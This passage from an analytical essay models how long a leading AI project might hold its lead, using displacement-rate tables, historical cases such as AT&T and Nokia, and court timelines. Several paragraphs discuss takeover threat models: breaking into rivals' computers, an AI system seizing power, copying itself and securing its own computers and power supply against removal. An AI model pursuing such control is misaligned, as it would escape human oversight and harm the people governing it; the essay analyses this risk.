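Suppose *g* is 30 percent.

| Length of a generation | Yearly displacement rate | Expected time in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.5% | 33 years |
| 1 year | 30% | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 98.6% | 3.3 months |

The leader lasts 3.3 generations on average in every row. If the risk of losing the lead in each generation stays the same, faster innovation shortens leads. But a leader that uses its best AI to build the next one may face less risk in each generation. With monthly generations, that risk would have to fall from 30 percent to about 0.3 percent to keep the yearly risk at 3.5 percent.

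A short lead could still be decisive, depending on how long the leader's plan takes. If the leader needs to stay ahead for only three generations, perhaps to break into its rivals' computers, it has a 34 percent chance of doing so. If it needs two years to build factories while a generation takes a month, it must stay ahead for 24 generations, and its chance falls to about 0.02 percent. The second plan would be realistic only if physical construction sped up along with software.

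Frequent changes of leader also give more projects a chance to make their lead permanent. Suppose each leader has a 2 percent chance of doing so before another project overtakes it. Over 20 successive leaders, the chance that one succeeds is 33 percent. High turnover is therefore reassuring about any particular leader, but much less so about whether some project will eventually gain a permanent lead.

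Courts would not necessarily speed up. The case that broke up AT&T took about ten years, and the first ruling on the FTC's attempt to break up Meta took almost five, long enough for nearly 60 generations of AI systems if a new one arrived every month. Governments can act much faster when they don't wait for a trial, as with the order to Anthropic, which took effect within hours.

### Which inferences from firms are sound

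A company that sells AI while people still direct most of the research is closely comparable to earlier dominant firms. Being first with a product has not usually been enough to keep a lead, and a company that relies only on having a better model should expect others to match it. Its lead is safer if it controls something rivals need, as AT&T did with its long-distance lines. In AI, exclusive access to computing power would be more worrying than a large number of users.

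Nokia's fall does not show that an AI system could never seize power. If none of 1,000 leading technology firms had ever taken over a country, a statistician could conclude that the chance of such a firm doing so was probably below 0.3 percent. But that limit would apply only to firms with similar abilities, and none of the 1,000 had a product that could do research, copy itself and act without employees.

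Google's and Microsoft's long dominance is equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that an AI system would rule permanently. Default settings, compatible software and contracts protected those companies, and all of these depend on customers and courts. An AI system acting for itself would need another source of security, such as control of its own computers and power supply. Until it had that, the people who ran those computers could remove it more easily than any competitor displaced IBM.
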